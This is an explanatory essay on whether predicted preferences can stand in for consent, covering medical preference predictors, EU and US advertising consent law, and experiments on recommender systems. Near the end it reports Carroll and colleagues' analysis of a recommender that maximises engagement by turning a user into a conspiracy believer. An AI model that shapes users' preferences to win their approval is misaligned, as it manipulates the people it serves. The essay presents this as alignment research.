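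Rid and Wendler described three roles for the prediction. As a discussion aid, it would be one more piece of information for doctors and relatives. As a weak default, doctors would follow it unless the surrogate objected. As a strong default, they would follow it unless they had compelling reasons to think that it contradicted the patient's values. A daughter who disagrees with the prediction can ignore a discussion aid and veto a weak default, but she has to convince the doctors that they have compelling reasons to reject a strong one.

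Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that doctors and relatives might feel bound, or even be legally bound, to follow a sufficiently accurate prediction of a patient's preferences. A prediction that a hospital introduced as an aid to discussion could therefore become a strong default without anyone deciding that it should.

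Critics of the original proposal also disliked inferring a patient's wishes from those of people of her age and religion. Brian Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They proposed adjusting a language model using the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and answers to questions, so that doctors could ask this "digital psychological twin" what she would want. Doctors can learn more about a patient from her emails than from her postcode, but she probably wasn't considering whether she would want a ventilator when she wrote them.

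Georg Starke and colleagues have since built a working predictor, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). It uses survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. It was right up to 70.6% of the time, more often than the participants' own partners. The improvement is modest, since surrogates in other studies were right about two thirds of the time, and the predictor covers a single yes-or-no decision.

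Better accuracy may not be enough. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, point out that a prediction can be right by chance. A doctor who chose a treatment by tossing a coin would not have respected the patient, even if it happened to be the treatment she wanted.

### Why a directive is more than evidence

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler quote, call it a mistake to treat an advance directive as just very good data on what a patient wants. Directives, in their words, are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A woman who writes one decides in advance and authorises others to carry out her decision. A last will works the same way. Even if a model predicted perfectly to whom she would leave her house, the prediction would not transfer ownership to that person.

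Funer and Hempeler conclude that directives are better than predictions in two respects. Directives are stronger evidence, because they record a preference the patient actually formed. They are also acts of self-determination, which an inference made by someone else cannot be. Better models could reduce or even reverse the first advantage, since a directive may be vague or 20 years old, but they could not reduce the second.

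Marco Annoni, a critic of the personalised predictor, argues that even an accurate prediction doesn't respect an incapacitated patient's autonomy. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that the same objection would apply to much of ordinary medicine, including emergency treatment of unconscious patients and some repeat prescriptions. They think respect for autonomy "exists on a spectrum", with a competent patient's decision first, then an advance directive, then her known or inferred values. In their view, choosing by her inferred values is still more respectful than relying only on what others think is good for her.

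This is convincing for unconscious patients, but it doesn't help Maya's service. Annoni worries that the same reasoning would let a doctor secretly give a placebo to a competent patient who would probably approve. Earp and colleagues answer that a competent patient's actual choices have priority and that deceiving her undermines them. Their spectrum ranks substitutes for a decision the patient can no longer make, so it doesn't cover Maya, who can still decide for herself.

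In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a later reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) add that the predictor should aim at a patient's deeper values, which may differ from what she would actually have chosen. If a man had always refused intravenous drugs because of a morbid fear of needles, they would not withhold the drugs for that reason once he was incapacitated. This may well be the kindest decision, but such a prediction is far from consent, because the man would have refused if asked while he was competent, and his doctors would have had to accept his refusal.

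Funer and Hempeler want more effort put into helping people write directives, so that fewer patients need predictions. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of such efforts have achieved little. They cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning affects medical decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Directives don't protect patients' autonomy if nobody writes, finds or follows them, so there is still a case for some kind of prediction.

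*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* proposes a compromise in which software would search for the patient's own relevant statements and show them to the surrogate instead of predicting an answer. For example, it might find an old email in which the patient said she would hate to live without being able to speak. The email is not an instruction to her doctors, but her daughter can read it and judge how seriously she meant it, which is harder to do from a probability.

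### A million predictions

Suppose a company uses a predictor that is 95% accurate to decide whether to share each of a million customers' viewing records. It will be wrong about 50,000 of them. The other 950,000 will get what they would have chosen, but they won't have given permission either. Raising the accuracy to 99% would reduce the errors to 10,000, but the company still wouldn't have asked any of the million customers.

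Now suppose that the predictor is equally accurate for all the customers, and that 200,000 of them had told the company in advance that it could act on its predictions.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the company to act on predictions | 190,000 | 10,000 |
| Did not authorise it | 760,000 | 40,000 |

Guessing wrong and acting without permission are separate problems. The 10,000 people in the top right can complain that the company guessed badly, but they had agreed to let it guess. The 760,000 in the bottom left can complain that the company acted without their agreement, even though it guessed correctly. Someone whose neighbour lets himself in to water her plants while she is away may still object to his coming in without asking, even if she wanted them watered. Better training would move people from the right column to the left, but the company could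 only move them to the top row by asking them.

An accuracy of 95% also does not show who bears the errors. If 95% of customers would agree to share their records, a company could reach this figure without a model by assuming that everyone agrees. All 50,000 errors would then fall on the people who would have refused, the group that most needs a right to refuse.

In practice, 95% is a generous assumption. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes language models that imitate specific people after receiving more than 500 of each person's answers. The models predicted further answers with an average accuracy of 71.7%, about 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked twice. That rate was therefore about 82%, so a predictor with 95% accuracy on questions like these would have to match people's answers more often than the people themselves did.

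In the medical debate, Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates manage, citing a study of language models trained on two-hour interviews. But the 85% in that study is likewise measured relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, so the models' plain accuracy was lower. People may be more consistent about resuscitation than about survey questions, though the studies don't establish this.

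### Inferring and acting

Maya's service first inferred from her records that she would accept the offer, then sent the list. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) defends the first kind of step. Under its Inference Principle, someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

Mainz imagines Jones, who often tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and discovers that owners of that truck tend to vote Republican. He correctly concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones would rather Tim did not know. Mainz thinks Tim has not violated Jones's privacy, because Jones told him about the truck, the other data were public, and it's hard to see how a series of innocent steps could end in a violation. He also follows the common view that merely knowing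 something about a person cannot violate that person's rights.

Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson argue that nobody can waive a right by accident. In their example, an actress named Annabel posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that it reveals a rare disorder she wants to keep private. Brian, a researcher, discovers the disorder from her DNA and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson argue that Annabel kept her right to privacy over the disorder because she never meant to disclose it.

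Mainz replies that on their view Sherlock Holmes would violate Annabel's privacy just by deducing the disorder from her stories at a party, and Tim might even have to put his fingers in his ears when Jones mentions the truck. Mainz adds that if consent is an act of communication, people can waive rights by accident, because what they communicate can differ from what they intend. The behavioural view may therefore not always protect people who share data carelessly.

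Mainz is persuasive about Tim and Holmes. But Brian also went to the newspapers, which is most of what seems wrong with his conduct. Mainz sometimes makes the stronger claim that a person who waives her privacy over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from it. Annabel would then have no privacy complaint even about the newspapers, which is much harder to accept.

The weaker claim is enough to justify ordinary recommendations. If the company obtained Maya's viewing history legitimately, it may infer that she sleeps badly and likes free offers, but it still needs her permission to tell a sleep-aid company. Mainz's principle doesn't justify inferences from improperly obtained data, and he is willing to grant that companies obtained much of their data that way.

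### The best case for acting on predictions

Prior authorisation is the strongest answer to the objection that a prediction lacks authority. Maya could tell her service to rent any film under $4 on a Friday if it predicts she would like it. This is actual consent, and it covers films she turns out to dislike. It doesn't cover a $20 film, however certain the company is that she would love it.

Patients could do something similar. Earp and colleagues want people to say in advance which data a predictor may use, and they welcome a suggestion that it could fill in a draft directive for the person to edit and approve while still competent. Funer and Hempeler, who otherwise prefer directives to predictions, also see a use for an algorithm that tells people how often others like them would choose resuscitation, as a prompt for their own thinking. A person who edits a draft directive has made a decision.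 But the value of the draft depends on how carefully people read it, because someone who approves it unread has done little more than accept a default.

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% said they would want a predictor if an accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2% were opposed. This is a good reason to offer everyone the choice. But it would be a mistake to infer a new patient's consent from what most people want, because that would again substitute a prediction for the patient's permission.

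The survey also shows that people have wishes about how others decide for them, as well as about the outcome. A woman may prefer her husband to decide, even if software would guess better, because she trusts him or wants him to be able to live with the decision. Relying on the software would then ignore something she cared about, even if it picked the right treatment. Another woman may want the software to spare her husband the decision, and insisting that he make it would be disrespectful to her.

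A friend can act on an inferred preference without asking when little is at stake and friends commonly let each other do such things. For example, it would be unreasonable for Maya to complain if a friend went to the bar and brought back her usual drink, but she could object if he paid for it with her card.

It also helps if the person notices the act and can easily undo it. If the service puts the wrong film in Maya's queue, she can delete it in a second. If it rents the wrong film and refunds her on request, it has still wronged her by spending her money without permission, but only slightly. If it sends a list of her late nights to another company, she cannot take back what that company has learned.

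## What does the law accept as consent to personalised advertising?

Maya cannot take back what a sleep-aid company has learned about her nights, so it matters whether anyone had to ask her first. European Union law requires a company to ask before most of the steps that lead to a personalised advert. Privacy laws in US states mostly let the company go ahead until she objects. Showing how accurately it predicted that she would agree does not help the company under either system.

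### One advert, from the cookie to the screen

Suppose Maya lives in France and reads a web page about insomnia one afternoon. The page lets an advertising company store a cookie on her laptop, a small file that the company can read later. Her streaming service works with the same company. When she opens the service that night, the company recognises the laptop. It combines her visit to the insomnia page with her late viewing and estimates that she is likely to buy a sleep aid, so the advert appears at 00:10.

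Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the company must get her consent before it stores or reads information on her device. There are exceptions, such as for a cookie that keeps track of a shopping basket. Combining the records and estimating what she will buy count as processing personal data, which the GDPR allows only on one of six legal grounds. One is her consent. Two others allow processing that the company needs to perform a contract with her, or to pursue a legitimate interest that her rights do not override.

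If the estimate reveals something about her health, the company normally needs her explicit consent. Even if she has agreed to everything, she can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop.

### Why a ticked box fails

Under the GDPR, Maya's consent is not freely given if she would suffer for refusing, and not specific if a single click covers both her film rankings and an advertiser's records. It is informed only if she can tell what will follow from her choice. The company must be able to prove that her consent met these conditions, and she must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it.

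Consent must also be unambiguous. In the leading case on this requirement, a German company called Planet49 ran an online lottery and showed entrants a pre-ticked box that allowed cookies for its partners' advertising. Entrants had to untick the box to refuse. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent* (2019) explains that this was not valid consent because entrants had not actively agreed. Pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count either, because wanting to win a prize does not mean agreeing to cookies. Planet49 also had to tell people how long the cookies would last and whether other companies could read them.

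The Court's main concern was evidence. HSF Kramer's *Cookie consent clarity* (2019) reports that the judges thought it impossible to establish objectively whether someone who left the tick in place had agreed, since that person might never have read the text beside it. Some entrants probably did read the text and were happy to leave the tick. The ruling disregards their agreement so that people who never read the text aren't counted as consenting. This seems fair, because a company can still get the willing entrants' consent by leaving the box empty and asking for one click.

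### Meta's other legal grounds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, argued for years that it did not need consent for personalised adverts. It first relied on its contract with users and then on its legitimate interests. The Court of Justice ruled on both arguments in July 2023. The case began when Germany's competition authority stopped Facebook from combining data from other websites and apps with people's accounts without their consent.

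*CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, a summary by the EU's rights agency (FRA), sets out the tests for relying on a contract or a legitimate interest. Processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to the main thing the contract provides. People join Facebook to keep in touch with others, and Facebook could offer that without tracking them elsewhere. To rely on a legitimate interest, Meta had to tell users what the interest was, use no more data than was strictly necessary for it, and show that users' rights did not outweigh it.

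The Court also considered whether people can freely give consent to a company they can hardly avoid. It held that consent can be valid even when the company is dominant, but that dominance is an important factor in judging it. It also held that the company must prove the consent was freely given.

In October 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national data protection authorities, ordered a ban on Meta's use of contract and legitimate interest as legal grounds for behavioural advertising. Meta challenged the order and lost on 9 December 2026. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Meta had failed to show that less intrusive means would not have served its interests. The court added that users could not reasonably have expected such use of their data without their consent. This last point goes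 against the idea that people accept tracking simply by continuing to use a service everyone knows is full of adverts.

### Sensitive facts that nobody disclosed

The GDPR gives extra protection to data on health, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Companies often infer such information from other data. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice considered a law that required officials to declare their partners' names, which the authorities then published online. The Court held that the extra protection applied because a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation.

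The 2023 judgment applied similar reasoning to browsing. When someone visits a website or app connected with a protected subject and the network links the visit to her account, the network is processing sensitive data if the visit can reveal such a fact. Visiting the site does not make the fact public, and clicking a "Like" button there does so only if she has explicitly chosen beforehand, with full knowledge, to make such information available to everyone.

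Maya's page on insomnia fits this reasoning fairly easily. Her late viewing is a harder case, because she might be ill, work nights or just like thrillers. The software may never label her an insomniac and may only calculate that she has a 1% chance of buying a particular product. If sensitive data included everything from which a good model could guess at someone's health, it would include most browsing histories. But if a company could avoid the rule by calling people "likely buyers of sleep aids" instead of "insomniacs", the rule would offer little protection. It makes more sense to ask what the prediction depends on. If it works mainly because it picks out people who sleep badly, the company is using information about their health, whatever it calls the category.

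Consent cannot make some personalised adverts lawful. The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using sensitive data to profile people for adverts, and from showing adverts based on profiling to anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor. An adult who would welcome adverts for insomnia treatments on Instagram cannot agree to let it use her health data to target them. The ban protects her more than a consent rule would and is also more paternalistic, though she can still search for treatments. Both bans cover only online platforms, so a streaming service that shows its own catalogue can fall outside them.

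### Consent or pay

In November 2023 Meta began asking its European users either to agree to personalised adverts or to pay for a version without adverts, which initially cost €9.99 a month on the web. Meta had some support from the Court of Justice, which had written that users who refuse must be offered an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms* read this as an apparent endorsement of such models. The legal scholar Nettesheim argues that nothing in the text or history of the GDPR obliges a company to serve people who refuse consent on the same terms as those who give it.

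The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) concluded that in most cases large platforms cannot obtain valid consent if users can only agree to personalised advertising or pay a fee. A person who does neither loses access, which can be a serious loss if her friends or professional contacts are all on one network. The Board did not ban fees, but it told platforms to consider a free third version with adverts that use less personal data or none. It said that offering one would weigh heavily in deciding whether consent was freely given.

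Industry groups raised several objections. Alliance Digitale's *Position paper on the EDPB's ongoing work on 'Consent or Pay' Models* (2024) accuses the Board of inventing a nearly compulsory free alternative and neglecting the freedom to conduct a business. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, argues that special rules for large platforms would create "a two-speed data protection regime". The privacy group noyb (2024) argues in a submission to the UK regulator that "consent or pay" makes people buy a fundamental right, and that a regulator who debates the appropriate fee becomes a price regulator for consent.

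The industry is right that somebody has to pay for a free service, and a reader who dislikes one newspaper's offer can usually go to another. But going elsewhere does not help someone whose family shares its photographs on Facebook, which is a good reason to treat large networks differently. The GDPR leaves room for this by requiring consent to be free in the circumstances. noyb's objection goes too far, since on its view even a small website could not charge a modest fee to replace the money it loses when someone refuses tracking.

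A second law, the Digital Markets Act, requires the largest platforms to get consent before using personal data from third parties for advertising, and to offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent alternative. In April 2025 the European Commission found that the choice Meta originally offered users broke this law, and fined the company €200 million, as Thurrott's *Meta to Offer New Ad Preferences in the EU* reports. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the decision a multi-billion-dollar tariff that would force the company to offer an inferior service.

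Meta had already added a version with "less personalised" adverts in November 2024. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes a further change due in January 2026, when users would choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised adverts and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The Commission said it would then gather evidence on how many people took up each option.

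BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, was not satisfied with the new screens. Its *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) credits Meta with removing a screen that told people they were "all set" before they reached the choice about personalisation. But users still choose first between paying and seeing adverts, and only those who accept adverts learn that a less personalised version exists. BEUC also thinks that Meta carries over people's earlier settings, so the fully personalised version is probably already selected for most of them. This looks a lot like Planet49's box, though BEUC infers it from the design and has no figures on what people saw.

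The less personalised version also interrupts people with advert breaks. BEUC argues that having less data does not force Meta to add them. Meta could reply that adverts chosen with less data earn less, so it has to stop people scrolling past them. The EDPB treats an alternative as equivalent if it differs only as far as the missing data makes necessary. Whether "necessary" includes making up lost income is probably the most important open question in this dispute, and it is hard to settle without seeing Meta's accounts.

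### What acceptance rates measure

Experiments give good reason to doubt the claim, sometimes made by companies, that high acceptance rates show people don't mind tracking. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the cookie notices that more than 80,000 visitors saw on a German website. More people accepted tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they could decide about each purpose or company. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively allow third-party cookies if notices listed each purpose separately with nothing ticked in advance.

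Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined 680 consent notices on popular UK websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal requirements they drew from European law. They then tested common designs on 40 people. Moving the refuse button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but each person saw many notices while browsing.

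People often agree to tracking without being tricked into it. In *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin used a browser extension to vary the cookie banners people saw on real websites. When accepting and refusing were equally easy, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding options behind an extra click changed their choices a great deal, but shading one button more strongly had little effect. Many people simply closed the banner.

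The share of people who accept can therefore range from almost none to more than half, depending on how much work each answer takes. Someone who has to tick six boxes to agree will rarely bother, but that doesn't show that she objects. Someone who clicks "accept" to get to a recipe has taken a clear affirmative action that the company can prove, but the click reveals little about what she wants. The GDPR's test is good at excluding silence but much less good at excluding clicks made only to dismiss the request.

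### A signal set once

American state laws start from the opposite default, which avoids most banners. Under California's Consumer Privacy Act, a company may sell someone's personal data, or share it for advertising based on their activity across different companies' sites, until they opt out. Colorado, Connecticut and other states have similar rules for targeted advertising. The table shows how each system treats Maya's advert, assuming she is an adult.

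| Step | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the cookie | The company needs her consent, unless the cookie is necessary for a service she asked for. | The company must give notice but need not ask. |
| Combining data from different companies | The company needs a legal ground, which for large networks now means consent in practice. | The company may do this until she opts out. |
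| Inferring that she sleeps badly | The company normally needs her explicit consent. | She can tell the company to limit its use of health information. |
| Showing the advert | Online platforms may not target it using health data, even if she agrees. | No general ban applies. |

Opting out of hundreds of companies one at a time is impractical, so several states require companies to treat a browser signal as an opt-out. The best known, Global Privacy Control, is sent to each site a person visits to show that she does not want her data sold or shared. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle California's claims, including that it had ignored these signals. From January 2027, a 2025 California law will require browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal.

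A signal that Maya sets once is usually better evidence of what she wants than 50 hurried clicks. She can set it after taking time to think about advertising in general, on a screen that no website designed. The signal therefore fits her reflective preference better than the clicks do, just as a plan to watch one episode may fit it better than what she does at 23:15.

A browser's privacy signal is better evidence of a person's choice only if she set it herself. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its browser would send an older signal, Do Not Track, by default. Advertising companies objected that the signal no longer reflected users' choices, and many ignored it. The objection clearly served their interests, but they were right that a default doesn't show what a person wants. They also relied on a default themselves, since they tracked everyone who had said nothing.

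A general signal is also better suited to refusing than to agreeing. Maya can sensibly refuse all tracking without knowing who would track her, just as she can put a "no salesmen" sign on her door. If she agreed to all tracking in advance, she wouldn't know which companies would collect what, so her consent would be neither specific nor informed. A browser could let her agree to particular purposes or make exceptions for sites she wants to support, but its settings would resemble a banner more as they became more detailed.

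The European Commission proposed browser signals in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. Websites would have had to respect the choices people made in their browsers. In *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, Dachwitz (2026) calls this the only proposal in the package meant to make life easier for users as well as companies, and describes intensive lobbying against it.

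The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that it drops the article on browser signals and instead lists six purposes for which cookies would need no consent, such as measuring adverts matched only to the page a person is reading. A site would also have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Someone who regularly visits 50 sites and always refuses could still face 150 requests a year.

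None of this is law yet. In September, 19 organisations asked for the signals to be restored and made binding for each company and purpose (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*). The European Parliament could still restore the signals. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, after which it has to negotiate with the member states.

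### Do personalised adverts benefit the people who see them?

The evidence that personalised adverts help people is mixed, so it is unclear how much people would lose under a strict consent rule. *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2023) compared products in adverts targeted at its participants with alternatives from an ordinary search. The advertised products cost roughly 10% more and came more often from poorly rated sellers. They were more relevant to participants than products picked at random, but largely because participants had already searched for them.

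Search is a demanding comparison for personalised advertising, because someone who has never heard of a product cannot search for it. That person may be glad to find out about it, even at a slightly high price. Personalisation can also help small sellers reach the few people who want what they make. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022), Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues found that losing data from outside Meta's services would raise the typical cost of gaining a customer by about a third, and that small advertisers would be hurt most. Consumers could bear some of that cost through higher prices or fewer specialist shops, though the study measured costs to advertisers, not benefits to buyers.

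The largest experiment, reported in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024), compared Facebook users who see adverts with a random 0.5% from whom Facebook has withheld them for years. The researchers asked 53,166 people across the two groups how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The median was about $32, with no significant difference between the groups. Adverts may therefore bother people very little, or their usefulness may make up for the annoyance. Several of the researchers worked for Meta. People's valuations of Facebook would also not reflect a bad purchase that they never connected with an advert.

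Even a well-designed consent banner does not protect people from scam adverts, which can do serious harm. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram that people in the EU saw billions of times. Meta can still contest this finding, which concerns fraud rather than targeting itself.

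### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. The Commission's *Commission strengthens consumer protection laws* (2026) describes the act as a way to give people the same protection online as offline. Its most important rule for consent would ban all traders from designing websites or apps in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Digital Services Act already contains a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and has exceptions for practices that other laws cover.

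The proposal would also extend the limits on adverts that profile minors or use sensitive data to traders outside online platforms, including Maya's streaming service. The service could no longer use her health data to target the sleep aid, even with her consent. It might still use her purchases to time the advert for late at night. The Commission's preferred option had included a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising leaves this out. A separate article restricts personalised prices for minors and vulnerable consumers when a trader knows with reasonable certainty who they are and harm is reasonably likely.

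Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the ideas in the proposed act but question whether it is coherent enough to protect people effectively. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the proposed rules could become a new cookie banner in practice, and notes that some of the limits cover only minors. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after the law enters into force.

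## Does a preference still count if the recommender helped to form it?

Consent rules mostly concern whether a person agreed to something, and seldom how they came to want it. Suppose Maya's streaming service offers her a year of its thriller channel for $60. She loves thrillers and says yes at once. But she hardly watched any before she joined the service, and for the past year the company has chosen what appears at the top of her screen.

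### The feedback loop

When a recommender system shows a person an item, it may change what she likes or simply get her into the habit of watching similar things. The service records her changed behavior, treats it as evidence of what she wanted, and uses it to choose what to show her next.

An invented example shows how far this could go in three weeks. Maya chooses between thrillers and documentaries. Her taste is the share of her picks that would be thrillers if the screen showed equal numbers of each, and it starts at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. The odds that she watches a thriller are the odds of her taste multiplied by the ratio of thrillers to documentaries on the screen. After each week, the service refills the screen in the proportions she watched that week, and her taste moves halfway towards that week's share of thrillers.

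| Week | Thrillers on the screen | Her taste for thrillers | Thrillers among what she watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 65% | 80% |

In the second week, the odds from the screen and the odds from her taste are both 3 to 2. Multiplied together, they give 9 to 4, or a probability of 69%. A company that looked only at the last column would think it was getting to know her better.

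Most of the rise doesn't require any change in taste. If Maya's taste had stayed at 60%, she would still have watched thrillers 77% of the time in the third week, because the service counts choices influenced by its own screen as evidence of her preference. Her viewing record would look almost the same whether or not her taste had changed. The company could test for a change by dividing the screen evenly in the fourth week. A viewer whose taste hadn't changed would go back to 60%, while Maya would now pick thrillers 73% of the time. Real tastes probably change much more slowly, and people also get bored, which pushes their taste the other way.

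Exposure, behaviour and preference can therefore change separately. Exposure is what the screen offers, behaviour is what Maya watches, and her preference is what she would choose from a fair selection or endorse after some thought.

### Experiments on entertainment

Experiments on films and videos, such as the five-week Netflix study by Zielnicki and colleagues, measure exposure and behaviour better than they measure preference. Someone who watches more films for five weeks because films fill her screen may or may not have come to like them more.

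Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied the loop over a longer period. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign of videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the software ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second.

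The first group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night during the campaign. Eight weeks later, their night use was still 3.6% higher. In the weeks after the campaign, the share of videos about games was about 4% larger in their feeds than in other people's, and the share of videos about books was about 2% smaller. The boost had changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos that a typical user receives in a day.

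Luo and colleagues think the software identified preferences that people already had. It had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it, and the reminders gave it the missing data. In support, they found that the categories that gained most tended to be ones celebrity fans had already been seeing. Live streams, which the ranking software doesn't control, gained no extra viewing.

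This is good evidence that the software changed what it showed people, but weaker evidence that the preferences were there beforehand. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, far less than games, which is odd if the software had discovered a taste for celebrities. People also became more likely to watch whatever the app recommended in almost every category. That could mean that the recommendations suited them better, or that they had got used to watching late at night. Someone may well enjoy celebrity videos at 3 a.m. and still wish that the app had not learned to recommend them. The researchers did not survey users, and they leave open whether the change was good for them.

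### Experiments on political feeds

Studies of political feeds can measure people's views more directly, because researchers can ask about opinions as well as record clicks. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users of X to spend about seven weeks of summer 2023 on either its algorithmic or its chronological feed. They assigned the feeds at random, and 4,965 people finished the study.

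X's algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than its chronological feed, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more than those who stayed on the chronological feed, and they were more likely to follow conservative activists.

They also ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined measure of views about policy and current events. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other side did not measurably change.

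People who switched the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, showed no significant change in opinion. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to. Among people who had newly switched to the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts rose by 9 percentage points even in the chronological feed. A chronological feed shows only accounts the user follows, so it looks like her own selection, but it can preserve the influence of an algorithm she has turned off.

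The asymmetry may have another cause. Only 24% of participants were using the chronological feed at the start, and people who deliberately choose it may react differently from everyone else. The results also come from one platform in one summer.

Experiments on YouTube recommendations found much smaller effects. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose the next from a list of four. Some participants saw two videos from each side, while others saw three from the side they had just watched and one from the other.

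The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos about 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them about 12 points less often. People picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points, so the change in what was on offer can largely explain the change in behaviour. Opinions barely changed, with nearly all the effects indistinguishable from zero and the few exceptions at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

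The videos could persuade people to some extent, because moderates' opinions varied with whether the researchers started them on a liberal or a conservative video. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months of viewing. The short viewing time is the most obvious way to reconcile their results with those from X, where people had seven weeks and could fill their feeds with new accounts. We can learn little about taste from either experiment. Still, the X result is a reason to take seriously the possibility that a feed can slowly and modestly change what a person wants.

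### Which Maya should the service serve?

If a system can change the preferences by which people judge it, its designers have to decide whose judgment counts. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that a person in state θ places on the system taking action a, which moves the world from situation s to s′. The action can also change θ. The system is supposed to maximise the sum of these values over time, but the sum is undefined until someone decides which θ to use at each step.

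In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time in effect score each recommendation by the preferences the person has at that moment. Over three steps, Bob's ratings would be −100, +100 and +100, a total of +100, so a system that plans at least that far ahead does best by making him a conspiracy theorist.

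The designers could use Bob's earlier preferences instead. This protects him if he starts as a sceptic. But if he was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would even try to persuade him again if he began to have doubts. Serving earlier preferences can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition urges him on until he becomes a poet, and continues to do so even though he hates being one.

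One reason to use Bob's later preferences is that people often judge an experience more accurately in hindsight. Maya may be right to be glad that she gave thrillers a chance. But a system can then win approval by changing the preferences used to judge it, as when Bob becomes a believer and approves of everything that made him one.

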